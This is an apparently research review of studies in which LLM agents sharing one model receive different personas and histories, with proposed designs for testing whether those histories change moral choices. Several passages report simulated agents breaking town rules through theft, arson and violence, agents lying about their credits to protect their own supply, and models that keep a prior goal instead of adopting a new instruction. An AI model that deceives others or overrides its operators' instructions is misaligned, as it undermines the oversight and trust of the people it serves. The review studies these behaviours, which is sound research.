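These figures seem to favour the view that training fixes an agent's priorities, since most personas had less effect than intended and later experience changed little. But the drift measure is rather insensitive. Atif and colleagues compare an agent's first two conversations with its complete record, which includes those two. For an agent with six conversations, a third of the record is therefore the early sample, which makes any real change look smaller. The experiences were also mild, as the agents argued about policy and never lost anything. On the other hand, some of the measured drift may only be inconsistency in the judge's labels.

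The agents also expressed less varied values than they were assigned, in that more of them combined traditional and survival values. This combination made up 10.3 percent of the assigned profiles, but 18.4 percent of the final ones for GPT-4o, 37.2 percent for Gemini and 39.2 percent for Gemma. Agents that were balanced on both scales became less common with all three models, though some rare combinations became more common. Atif and colleagues attribute the distortion to repeated interaction, but since so few agents drifted, most of it was probably there from the start.

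This is a surprising result for a model default, because earlier studies usually found that language models lean toward Western, liberal positions. The discussion topics might explain it. Arguments about unemployment benefits or fair prices for farmers concern economic security, which the judge could easily classify as a survival value. The same agent might express quite different values when discussing religion or art. This is one reason to require that a value difference hold across unrelated situations.

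Other parts of a persona can also interfere with its stated values. Agents with a persuasive communication style had roughly three to five times the baseline odds of being unfaithful to their assigned values. In a follow-up with 82 personas, Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details and left the assigned values. Strict faithfulness rose to 71 percent for GPT-4o and 68.3 percent for Gemini, but only to 39 percent for Gemma. Some of the gain might come from the smaller sample, which covered the combinations of values evenly, but the result suggests that details such as age, country and occupation can make an agent less faithful to its assigned values.

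Any study of how agents' histories affect their values therefore needs to measure those values on the first day. Suppose a designer gives an agent secular values, and a month later it defends tradition. Without the first measurement, researchers can't tell whether the month's events changed the agent or it would have defended tradition from the start.

### Written boundaries where agents can die

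MICROVERSE, a simulation by Ng and colleagues, ran 25 agents on Claude Haiku 4.5. Their personas range from a raider who despises weakness to a medic who will not refuse aid to the dying. One ruthless agent, Mire, starts with no moral boundaries. Each agent loses one, two or three units of water per tick, depending on the condition, and dies permanently when it runs out. Agents can trade for water, take it from a neighbour by force, or loot the dead.

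In nine runs of up to 300 ticks, agents added 111 moral boundaries to their written profiles. The largest group, 27, concerned self-deception. For example, Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, wrote "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." One might have expected more new rules about sharing or taking water in a desert where others are dying of thirst.

The reflection prompt may be part of the reason. It never mentions self-deception, but comparing old and new profiles invites self-examination. Ng and colleagues therefore warn against treating the additions as evidence of self-knowledge. The same theme also appeared in agents as different as Seraveth, a teacher and the leader of a cult, which looks more like one model describing change in its usual way than like agents growing apart.

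Agents rarely revised their profiles in a second study, which ran for 40 ticks and varied how much important experience an agent needed before it reflected. Five of 25 agents made a revision at the lowest threshold, two of 25 at the middle one and one of 25 at the highest, or 8 of 75 overall. This rate partly reflects the prompt, where agents also read that most reflections change nothing and that this is the expected outcome.

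Deaths make the revisions harder to interpret. In one set of three runs, nine agents changed their boundaries when water cost least, and only four did in each of the harsher conditions. Nearly all the agents died, and those in harsher conditions probably had less time to reflect, so the lower counts don't necessarily show that scarcity made agents more steadfast. Survival also depended on the persona. Mire survived four of its nine runs, while the helpful agents survived about 5 percent of the time. Ng and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that ruthlessness helps, but it does mean some personas had more chance to change than others.

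Hale, a water trader, had the same persona in all nine runs, which makes it the closest test here of how experience alone changes an agent. In six runs, Hale died before reflecting. In another, it revised its profile five times and eventually described itself as "capable of self-deception", but never completed a trade. So the same model and persona produced different written profiles after different experiences. Testing whether the profiles reflect different priorities would require giving the different versions of Hale the same choice, such as whether to sell water to a dying stranger at full price.

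Counting boundaries also overstates moral change. In one run, the ruthless agents gained a net nine boundaries. After Ng and colleagues merged close paraphrases and classified the rest, the net gain in boundaries that protect others was one. They classified the boundaries using keywords and one person's corrections.

The simulation records every attack, trade and theft from the dead. Researchers could use that record to check whether agents attack less often after adding a rule against violence, but the published analysis compares profiles only with earlier profiles.

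### Violence and theft in a shared town

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) measured harmful acts as one of the main outcomes in *Emergence World*. They ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for up to fifteen days. Agents need credits to recharge their energy, and die if it runs out. They can punch each other, steal credits and burn buildings, although the town's rules forbid all three.

Most of the results compare whole towns. In the town that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived and none committed any of these crimes. In the Grok 4.1 Fast town, violence and arson spread quickly and every agent was dead within four days. The towns had the same roles and rules, so these results are evidence about differences between models, not about how far agents on the same model can diverge.

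The fifth town combined agents on four models, and for this one Akkil and colleagues report violations agent by agent. Three of its agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash:

| Agent | Role | Recorded violations | Share of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | 114 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | 102 | 3.1% |
| Anchor | Conflict mediator | 3 | 0.6% |

Same-model agents in one town can therefore differ by more than a factor of ten in how often they break rules against harming others. They had different roles, but the role descriptions would have suggested a different order. Anchor's role was to create conflict, with physical confrontation listed among the means, yet Anchor had the lowest rate of the three. The agents' experiences may have mattered more, such as an early feud that kept going. Anchor also took only about 500 actions, compared with more than 3,000 for Mira,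 so it had less time to get into a feud. A single run cannot separate the effects of role and experience, but rerunning the town with the same roles, or with Flora's and Anchor's roles exchanged, would start to.

The clearest case of an agent choosing differently involves Kade, a risk researcher that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two of the towns. In the all-Claude town, Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions.

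Kade had the same weights and role in both towns, and theft is a high-stakes choice, at least for the victim. Akkil and colleagues see the episode as normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. But Kade's situation differed between the towns, as well as its history. Nobody burned Kade's home in the all-Claude town, so Kade never had the same reason to retaliate there. Both versions of Kade might have been equally willing to steal from someone who had twice destroyed their home.

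Both thefts were also from Flora. If the fires had made Kade care less about other people's property, we would expect it to steal from strangers too, or at least be more willing to. The thefts look more like hostility toward one agent, the counterpart of an attachment to one friend. A stronger test would place both versions of Kade in a third town and let each find an unguarded purse belonging to someone it had never met.

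Akkil and colleagues also report that Grok agents committed violations in 4.6 percent of their actions in a town of their own and 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Living among less violent agents might have restrained them. However, the first figure covers all ten roles and the second covers only three, so the difference in roles could explain some of the drop.

The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion. The Claude town had no crimes, but it had more confirmed deception than any other. In 18 cases, an agent told others it had no credits and was about to shut down while the town's ledger showed that it still had some. These false claims suggest that some agents put their own supply of credits before honesty, though someone who counted only crimes would conclude that the town's agents put the rules before their own survival. The figure of 18 exaggerates how common this was, because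 a single lie to five agents counted as five cases.

Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town. They write that repeated runs showed a similar broad pattern, but they don't estimate how much an individual agent's conduct varied from run to run. They also chose cheaper models over each company's strongest, so agents built on stronger models might behave differently.

### What each study can and cannot show

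| Study | How the agents differed | Costly choices | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takata and colleagues | Name and position at the start, then memory | None | Accumulated text changes a small model's answers to a personality test | Whether the types would survive a retest or affect a moral choice |
| He and Zhang | Persona and the opinions they heard | Minor | Experience and other agents' opinions can change how often an agent acts in a certain way | Whether the agent's priorities changed or only its beliefs |
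| Zhang and colleagues | Assigned stance and conversations | None | Neutral agents share a lean, and campaigns shift average ratings | Whether agents with the same stance come to rank goods differently |
| Atif and colleagues | Assigned values, demographics and style | None | Many assigned values never appear in conversation | Whether harsher experiences would cause more drift |
| Ng and colleagues | Persona and experiences | Yes, including death | Agents sometimes rewrite their stated boundaries | Whether experience caused the edits, or whether conduct changed |
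| Akkil and colleagues | Model, role and experiences | Yes, including death | Same-model agents can differ greatly in how often they do harm | Whether role, history or chance caused the difference |

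## Giving agents histories that could change a moral choice

Kade stole from Flora after Flora had burned down its home, but nobody had planned the fires, and much else differed between Kade's two towns, so we can't tell whether the fires led to the theft. To learn how a history affects an agent, a researcher has to assign the history, as doctors assign a drug in a trial. The researcher must decide whether the agent lives through the events or reads about them, which events to include, how many and in what order, and whether the agent's memory holds the events themselves or a summary.

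### Lived and narrated histories

A lived history comes from running the simulation. The agent makes choices and stores what it observes of the results, so its memory contains what the harness would normally put there. However, agents help to produce their own histories. A generous agent lends more often and so meets more swindlers, so comparing swindled agents with the rest partly compares generous agents with cautious ones. Lived histories also differ in hundreds of details that the researchers did not choose.

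A narrated history is text that the researcher writes and places in the agent's memory. The researcher controls every word and can produce thousands of histories with little effort. But the agent hasn't made the choices described or faced their consequences, and a history like "you returned a lost wallet" is similar to a persona like "you are honest". This makes it harder to tell whether the agent has learned from an event or is playing a role.

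A researcher can give agents a lived history and still largely control how they differ. The researcher runs a town for a month, stops it, and copies one agent's whole memory. The server then makes a borrower repay one copy and disappear without repaying the other, so the copies share a lived past except for that event. The researcher should test them soon afterwards, because every further random draw adds other differences.

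### An unrelated good deed

*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) uses the simplest kind of narrated history, a single line. In one item, the model plays Alex, who has been credited €30 by a utility company by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Just before the decision, the prompt includes a record of something unrelated that Alex did last week, either a good deed, a bad deed or something neutral such as "having an opinion".

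The deeds came from a collection in which people had rated everyday actions as good, neutral or bad. La Cava and Tagarelli combined them with decisions about helping, fairness, honesty and duty, and tested eight open models on 120 pairings. They recorded the probability each model gave each option instead of sampling an answer, which avoided noise from random sampling. They also rotated the option letters, because a bias toward the letter A could otherwise look like a moral preference.

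The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of the most moral option. The first two columns of figures compare a good or bad deed with a neutral record.

| Model | Good deed | Bad deed | Gap between good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 | −5.6 | 15.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 | −2.2 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 | −1.9 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 | −1.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | −0.5 | 4.3 |
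| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −1.5 | 2.4 |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.1 |

An Alex with a good record and an Alex with a bad one count as two agents on the same model only in a minimal sense, but the gap between them was statistically significant in five of the eight models. The estimates are rough, with a 95 percent interval of 6.8 to 24.6 points for Gemma 2 9B. All eight models are also small, with one to nine billion parameters, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a leading model.

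Good deeds had the larger effect in seven of the eight models, and no bad deed effect was distinguishable from zero on this scale. A one-line misdeed may be too weak a treatment. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports that prolonged exposure to negative everyday stories made most models less accurate on a set of moral questions, including ones about privacy, violence and deception, while highly aligned models stayed fairly stable. But a model's accuracy might fall either because it now ranks goods differently or because a long stretch of grim text makes it worse at answering questions.

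La Cava and Tagarelli also tested histories in which a different named person did the same good deed, and histories that replaced the deed with a favourable event that had no moral content. In Gemma 2 9B, Alex's own good deed multiplied the odds of the most moral option by about 2.8, compared with about 1.8 for someone else's deed and about 1.5 for the favourable event. A good part of the effect therefore did not depend on Alex having done anything. Across the eight models, Alex's own deed had a clearly larger effect than someone else's in four, and someone else's deed still had a clear effect in three.

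An experiment on histories needs both comparisons. Without them, a researcher could attribute a change to an agent's history when any kindly worded sentence in the prompt would have produced it.

### A history that the model encodes but hardly uses

La Cava and Tagarelli also examined the models' internal activity. For each model, they averaged the activity that followed good records and subtracted the average for neutral records. The result is a direction in the model's activity, like the one Lu and colleagues found for the assistant character. On records and decisions not used to calculate the direction, the activity lay further along it after the good record than after the neutral one in 71 to 93 percent of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

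They then added the direction to the model's activity while it processed a prompt with a neutral record. In one item, Casey can hold a friend's place in a queue for 30 minutes, for 15 minutes or not at all, and Casey's record mentions only a change of look. Without the direction, Gemma 2 2B assigned a probability of 30.3 percent to holding the place for the full 30 minutes. Adding the direction raised this to 99.5 percent, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.9 percent. This example is extreme, since the largest average rise at the same strength was 17.1 points, but it shows that the direction can change a decision even when the prompt stays the same.

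In OLMo 2 7B, the direction distinguished good records from neutral ones in 75 percent of pairs, but a good deed raised the probability of the moral option by only 0.9 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect. So the model carried information about the history, but that information had little effect on its choices. There was some effect, because the 2.4-point gap between good and bad deeds was distinguishable from zero. Amplifying the direction also moved the model's choices by five or six points.

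If two agents choose alike, a researcher therefore can't conclude that the history left no trace in the model. A larger dose, or a dilemma on which the model is less certain, might lead them to choose differently. Finding the history in a model's activity also doesn't show that two agents have different values. The direction might stand for something like "this character is a good person", in which case adding it would make the model play a different character.

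### Taking over another agent's record

An inherited trajectory is a middle option between a lived history and a narrated one. The tested agent receives the full record of another agent's actions and their results, then continues it as if it were its own. Every tested agent can receive the same record, including the prices, messages and small decisions that a one-line history leaves out.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents trade stocks for a fund. The designers instructed the agents to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to care about the environment. Newer models trading alone kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had given in to the messages. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the same direction, but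 GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini went back to maximising profit.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether a model's own past actions could outweigh a new instruction. They had each model trade for profit for 15 steps, then changed its instructions to say that it should minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually adopted it, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

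This is good evidence that a record of actions can redirect an agent, but weak evidence about values. The goals came from a prompt, and the models may simply have continued the pattern, as an agent acting from habit would. The effect was also much weaker when the task was to put emergency room patients in order, where most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini.

Some of the apparent drift came from the inherited portfolio. In a version where the goal changed partway through, several models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Agents with different histories, like the two lenders, therefore need equal possessions before the test.

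### Arguments and books

A history can also consist of things an agent has heard or read. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions and 40.6 percent of its behaviours, meaning what it said it would do or did with simulated tools. When the other model tried to persuade it with facts and data, the share of changed positions rose to 72.7 percent.

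Reading had a much smaller effect. Geng and colleagues gave the models political books and speeches of up to 80,000 words, then asked them about 51 political issues. GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent of its positions and 10.1 percent of its behaviours. Grok 4 changed the most positions, 27.2 percent. When the models researched the works on the web instead, GPT-5 changed only 1.7 percent of its positions, perhaps because the research agent kept short excerpts and summaries.

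It would help to know how often these answers flip when a model answers the same question twice with nothing in between. Geng and colleagues do not report that rate. Suppose a model picks one of two options with probability p each time. Two independent answers then differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

This can never exceed 50 percent. GPT-5's 54.7 percent is slightly above that limit, so chance is a poor explanation for it. Even to come close, the model would have had to answer practically every question at random. But chance could produce the whole 13.5 percent after reading if GPT-5 gave its usual answer about 93 percent of the time.

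The shifts depended on the book, which suggests that they were systematic. Grok 4 changed 51.0 percent of its positions after Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* and 15.7 percent after John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. If the flips were only noise, the rate should be about the same whichever book the model was given. Stated positions also tended to move toward the politics of the text. This is better evidence than the statistical tests Geng cites in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) to argue that the shifts are systematic. The tests in the paper compare models and persuasion techniques with one another, and one model could flip more often than another because its answers are noisier.

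Even a real shift of this kind would be little evidence of how experience affects an agent's values. In a debate, the agent's context contains arguments about the same dilemma it is then asked about, so it may only have accepted an argument. Geng and colleagues also chose moral and safety questions on which models from different companies initially disagreed, which made the models' positions easier to change. A history meant to test for a change in values should contain events and not discuss the later dilemma.

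An experiment that gives agents different histories should control for the tone of those histories. Geng and colleagues found the sentences in several books that were most relevant to each political question and masked them. After reading the conservative books, Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its answers on a set of ten topics, and it still changed 90 percent with the 200 most relevant sentences masked. The general framing of the text seems to have caused most of the change. Two histories that differ in mood and vocabulary might therefore lead to different choices even if the events in them had no effect.

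### Events in which good conduct pays or fails

Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, gave agents lived histories and varied how one character's good deeds turned out. Seven followers, all running on GPT-4o, spent 30 days in a valley with scarce food. They could share food, form alliances, exploit resources or rob each other. A respected elder named Yuri was generous throughout, and every agent read a daily summary of the others' actions.

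At the end of each day, the agents reflected and revised their ratings of how much they valued each of the four kinds of act. Liao and colleagues added the ratings for alliances and sharing and subtracted those for exploitation and robbery to get a score from −4 (selfish) to +4 (prosocial). Some followers started with a selfish persona and others with a prosocial one. The table compares their average scores in the first and last five days.

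| Condition | Selfish followers | Prosocial followers |
|---|---|---|
| Yuri's good deeds succeed | −0.16 to 0.88 | 0.26 to 0.90 |
| Yuri's good deeds fail | −0.65 to −0.60 | −0.62 to 0.73 |
| Yuri succeeds through powers that others lack | −0.71 to −0.21 | −0.59 to 0.63 |
| Yuri succeeds, but followers do not reflect on this | −0.61 to −0.06 | −0.62 to 0.68 |

The selfish followers became prosocial when generosity worked and hardly changed when it failed. Reward and punishment are therefore a promising way to give same-model agents different histories, since the elder's intentions can stay the same while only the result changes.

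The prosocial followers' score, by contrast, rose by more than a point even when Yuri's good deeds failed, and ended almost as high as when the deeds succeeded. So whether a history affects an agent may depend on the agent's persona. An experiment that gives all its agents a kind persona, or leaves them with the model's helpful default, could miss an effect that selfish agents would show.

The scores are a weak measure of values because each condition had only three runs and the agents wrote the ratings themselves when prompted to. Conduct also changed when Yuri succeeded, with exploitation and robbery falling by about 65 percent between the first and last days. But even a selfish agent has good reason to be generous after seeing generosity rewarded. The later test therefore has to state what the agent would lose by choosing each option, as with the refused loan.

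### Dose and order

La Cava and Tagarelli varied the number of good deeds in a prompt while keeping its length the same. Each prompt contained three records, of which none, one, two or three were good deeds and the rest were neutral. In Gemma 2 9B, the second and third good deeds each roughly doubled the odds of the most moral option. The effect rose steadily with the number of good deeds in five of the eight models. Bad deeds had less predictable effects. As they accumulated, only Llama 3.2 3B's choices became steadily less moral, while Qwen 2.5 7B's shifted toward the moral option, as those of a person making amends might.

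A longer history can also change what agents say and what they do at different speeds. When Geng and colleagues varied the persuasion from two to ten rounds, agents' stated positions changed early and then levelled off, while their behaviour kept changing. The opinions agents state after a short history might therefore be a poor guide to how they would act after a long one.

A large dose also makes it more likely that a change in beliefs explains the agent's later choices, because an event that happens more often is stronger evidence about the world. Several moderate doses are therefore more useful than one extreme dose, and the researcher can check whether the choices change with the dose.

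There is much less evidence about whether the order of events matters. In another of Liao and colleagues' games, Yuri was generous for two weeks and then, on day 15, began to exploit and rob. Scores fell among both prosocial and selfish followers, then recovered among the prosocial ones but kept falling among the selfish ones. This might reflect the order of events, but the same amount of generosity and robbery could have had the same effect in any order. Liao and colleagues did not run the reverse, with an elder who robs for two weeks and then reforms. If the two versions ended differently, order would be the likely reason.

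Until someone runs such a test, it seems best to give half of the agents the events in one order and the other half the reverse. In a memory system like the one in Smallville, later events have an advantage anyway, because the software gives more weight to recent memories.

### Raw events, summaries and trained memory

Storing the events as they happened keeps the detail and gives every agent exactly the text the researcher chose. But the software may never retrieve one of these memories when an agent faces an unrelated decision, as with the fraud and the missing child.

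A summary is shorter and more general, so it applies to more situations. "People I trusted have let me down" could affect choices about the loan, the search and the relief fund. But a summary can turn into an instruction. If the model writes "from now on I put myself first", a later selfish choice may show only that the agent follows its notes. The model's default can also shape every summary.

Liao and colleagues' results suggest that summarising matters. Selfish followers changed by 1.04 points when they reflected on the role model and by 0.55 when they did not. But part of this difference may come from the study's design, because agents also revised the ratings behind the score during the reflection step. A cleaner test would give one group only the raw events, another only the summary, and a third both, and compare their choices.

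*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* also compares ways to make agents imitate people, in this case 100 respondents to a long-running British survey, using fifteen rounds of their answers. Some agents had only a demographic profile. Others also had the respondent's full history in the prompt, or the five events most relevant to each question. The paper's own system, LifeMem, combined five retrieved events with an adapter, a small set of additional weights for each agent that training updated after every round. LifeMem is therefore a borderline case for this report, because its agents share a base model but not all their weights.

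The study measured how far the agents' answers were from the distribution of human answers, so lower figures are better. With Llama 3.1 8B, the distance was 7.15 for profiles alone, 5.29 with retrieved events, 4.93 with full histories and 3.45 with LifeMem. Full histories did worse than retrieved events with another of the three models. Adapters are attractive because they affect every answer, whether or not the software retrieves the right memory. But an adapter changes the model's weights, so only the text-based versions in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* are evidence about agents that share one model.

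Replacing the respondent's own trajectory with random events still reduced the distance from 7.15 to 5.57, most of the reduction achieved with retrieved events. As with Alex's good deed, much of the benefit came from having some history in the prompt, regardless of whose it was. The outcomes were also survey answers, so even a large improvement would not show that the agents had come to make different moral choices.

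### Two histories of a promise

These results suggest a way to write a pair of histories that differ in as little as possible. In the first, keeping a promise pays:

> In spring you promised Oren, the miller, to help repair the mill on the first day of the wool fair. When the day came, you worked at the mill until dark. Because you kept your promise, you gained 20 coins on your wool. A week later, you lost 20 coins on your wool because the weather changed. You now have 100 coins, and the mill is working again.

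In the second, keeping it is costly:

> In spring you promised Oren, the miller, that you would help to repair the mill on the first day of the wool fair. When the day came, you kept your promise and worked at the mill until dark. Because you kept it, you lost 20 coins on your wool. A week later, because the weather changed, you gained 20 coins on your wool. You now have 100 coins, and the mill is working again.

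The two texts contain the same words, with "gained" and "lost" exchanged. Both agents made the same promise and kept it, so neither has the better moral record. They end with the same savings, and Oren gets his mill back in both. Prices at a fair can rise or fall after a day's delay, so both versions are believable.

The two histories still differ in order, since the first agent gains and then loses, while the second loses and then gains. A model might respond to how a story ends, so the researcher can write two more versions in which the change of weather comes before the fair, and give each of the four texts to a quarter of the agents. If the reward matters, its effect should appear in both orders.

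The agents might also draw different conclusions about the world, with one learning that keeping promises makes money and the other that it loses money. Adding the same sentence to every version would reduce this difference, such as "The town's records show that people lose money by keeping promises about as often as they make money." The later dilemma should then state what the agent will lose by keeping its promise this time. As with the loan, it would also help to ask each agent what it expects to happen.

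Three more histories would help to interpret a difference in the agents' choices. In one, a neighbour makes and keeps the promise, which tests whether the effect depends on the agent having done so itself. In another, the agent keeps its word, but the weather causes both the gain and the loss, so keeping it has no consequence for the agent. The third is empty and shows how the model chooses by default. If the agents choose differently, swapping their memories can help check whether the memories are the cause.

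For the summarised version, the model reads each history and writes down what the agent has learned. The researcher should read these lessons before running any dilemma, because the model might well draw nearly the same lesson from opposite experiences. It might write "a promise is worth keeping even when it hurts" after a history in which keeping a promise hurt the agent, and "keeping my word was the right thing to do" after one in which it helped. Two agents that received only these summaries would have little reason to differ.

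A single episode will probably have a small effect, because both histories describe an agent that keeps its word. La Cava and Tagarelli's results suggest that a past good deed makes many models more likely to choose the moral option later. Liao and colleagues' prosocial followers also became more prosocial whether or not generosity was rewarded. With three or four episodes that vary the promise, the people and the kind of reward, the outcome would be more likely to affect the agent's choice. The agent would also have more reason to expect the same outcome next time, so it becomes more important for the dilemma to state what the agent would lose by choosing the moral option.

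## Choosing moral dilemmas on which agents can disagree

Suppose a researcher gives half of the agents a history in which keeping a promise helped them, and the other half a history in which it hurt them. Whether any effect appears depends on the dilemma the agents then face. If the model with no history saves a drowning child 99 times out of 100, agents with either history will almost always save the child, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that histories make no difference.

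### How near-certainty hides an effect

The odds of an option are the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it. If the model chooses an option with default probability p, a history that multiplies the odds by k changes the probability to

p′ = kp / (1 − p + kp)

In Gemma 2 9B, each extra good deed roughly doubled the odds of choosing the most moral option, so 2 is a plausible value for k. The table compares an agent whose history doubles the odds with one whose history halves them.

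| Default | Odds doubled | Odds halved | Gap between the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| 80% | 89% | 67% | 22 points |
| 95% | 97% | 90% | 7 points |
| 99% | 99.5% | 98% | 1.5 points |

Each history changes the odds by the same factor in every row, but the gap almost disappears in the last row. If the model picks an option 99 percent of the time by default, a history would have to divide the odds of that choice by about 100 to make it an even chance.

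Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found the same pattern when changing the form of a question instead of an agent's history. Huang put twenty dilemmas to ten recent models in many equivalent forms. A model gave the same verdict in every form when it clearly favoured one course of action, but its verdict often depended on the form when it rated the two courses about equally acceptable. Two models looked equally steady for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was robust, since its verdicts hardly changed even though it was close to a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three, so the form of the question had few chances to affect its verdicts. A set of dilemmas that suits one model may therefore be useless for another.

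The choice of dilemmas also matters when testing people. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016) compares healthy people with patients who have damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on. The patients answered "yes" less often on most high-conflict dilemmas, but the two groups did not differ on low-conflict ones. A test with only low-conflict dilemmas would have missed this difference. The study was small, however, with only sixteen participants.

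Even in dilemmas that look clear-cut, a model's choices can shift. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short unrelated stories, such as one about a picnic or a foul smell, before moral scenarios. In ambiguous scenarios, the stories shifted the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The shifts were generally smaller in clear-cut scenarios, but unpleasant stories still lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral option by about 30 points. People find these scenarios clear-cut, but such a small model may have been unsure about many of them. Researchers therefore need to measure what the model they are testing chooses by default, rather than rely on human opinion.

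Suitable dilemmas may also be scarce. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models to assign blame in 2,939 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1 percent of cases, and DeepSeek V3 in 86.6 percent. On a conflict where a model gives its most common verdict at most 80 percent of the time, three answers will all match at most 52 percent of the time. So at most about 8 percent of these conflicts can have been that open for GPT-4.1, and at most about 28 percent for DeepSeek V3. The models ran at a fairly low temperature, which makes sampling favour the likeliest answer, and a higher temperature would leave more conflicts open.

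### Models that agree on average

The correlations between the ten models in Huang and colleagues' study are 0.99 to 1.00, but this doesn't show that a model has few open questions, because the correlations compare only ten averages per model, one for each value. Suppose 100 dilemmas set honesty against kindness. If one model chooses honesty in the first fifty and kindness in the rest, and another does the reverse, they will disagree on every dilemma even though their averages are identical.

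In the same study, averages hid disagreement among the human participants. The average profile of the 47 participants had a correlation of 0.99 with the average profile of the models, even though some pairs of participants had almost opposite priorities. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared models dilemma by dilemma, and any two of their four models gave the same verdict in only 63 to 77 percent of cases. They used different models and questions, so this doesn't contradict the correlations, but it suggests that models with similar profiles can still disagree on many dilemmas.

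Pooling choices from different sets of scenarios can even produce a ranking that a model shows in none of them. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models choose the worse of two moral violations. They used six sets of scenarios and presented the options in both orders. In the pooled choices, four of the models had nearly the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. A researcher who compares only pooled rankings could therefore miss real differences between agents.

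Huang and colleagues also ran their models at the lowest temperature, so the answers do not show how close each decision was. In one sample question, a parent learns that a former partner plans to take their three-year-old to a new girlfriend's house for a day on a bouncy castle, despite an agreement to discuss such introductions first. The parent can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting about the agreement, focus on the child's enjoyment, or appeal to family traditions. Proposing a meeting seems the obvious answer, and agents with different priorities might all choose it, even if some came closer than others to choosing differently.

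Agents' stated values may not match their choices, although asking for them is easier than using dilemmas. Huang and colleagues also gave the models a standard questionnaire that asked them to rate how closely short portraits of people resembled them. The correlation between these stated values and the values in their choices averaged 0.32, compared with 0.41 for the human participants. Each correlation rests on ten pairs of numbers, so these figures are rough, but they are low enough to make a questionnaire a poor replacement for dilemmas. The dilemmas also had a limitation, since they were requests for advice in which the model had nothing to lose.

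Models also give less varied reasons than people do. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements on 1,618 real dilemmas and asked each model for as many judgements as people had given. They sorted the values in the explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of mentions by models and 35.2 percent of mentions by people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent for models and 5.5 percent for people.

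Some of this gap is expected, because the human explanations came from many people, while each model was a single respondent answering repeatedly. But this is the relevant comparison for a town of same-model agents, because one model has to supply all the variety. Even on the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. A dilemma that divides people is therefore only a candidate until it passes the pilot. Dilemmas that set autonomy against a less common value may be particularly likely to fail.

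### What assigned personas do to moral answers

If no text could move a model's moral answers, careful selection of dilemmas would be pointless. The best evidence that text can do so comes from personas. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 100 personas to each of fifteen models and asked 30 questions from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. These ask for ratings from 0 to 5 on matters of harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each persona answered each question ten times, which made it possible to separate two kinds of variation:

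- Variation within a persona is the standard deviation of its repeated answers to one question, averaged over all personas and questions.
- Variation across personas is the standard deviation of the personas' mean answers to one question, averaged over all questions.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, answers varied by about 0.009 points within personas and 0.75 across them. Grok 4 was much less consistent within personas, at 0.30 points, but varied about as much across them, at 0.77. In all fifteen models, answers varied more across personas than when the same persona repeated a question, although a very low temperature kept the variation within personas small. Variation across personas differed little between models, from 0.66 to 1.04 points. Even after training by their companies, all of these models gave moral answers that personas could change.

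A dilemma in which an agent must choose between fairness and preventing harm avoids a ceiling in the ratings of these values, because an agent that rates both highly must still give one up. Without a persona, the models already rated fairness at 4.41 and harm at 4.11 on average, compared with about 2.5 for loyalty and authority, so most personas had little room to raise the fairness and harm ratings. This could explain why personas shifted fairness ratings less than they shifted the average rating in all fifteen models, and harm ratings less in thirteen, though the models might also hold these values more firmly.

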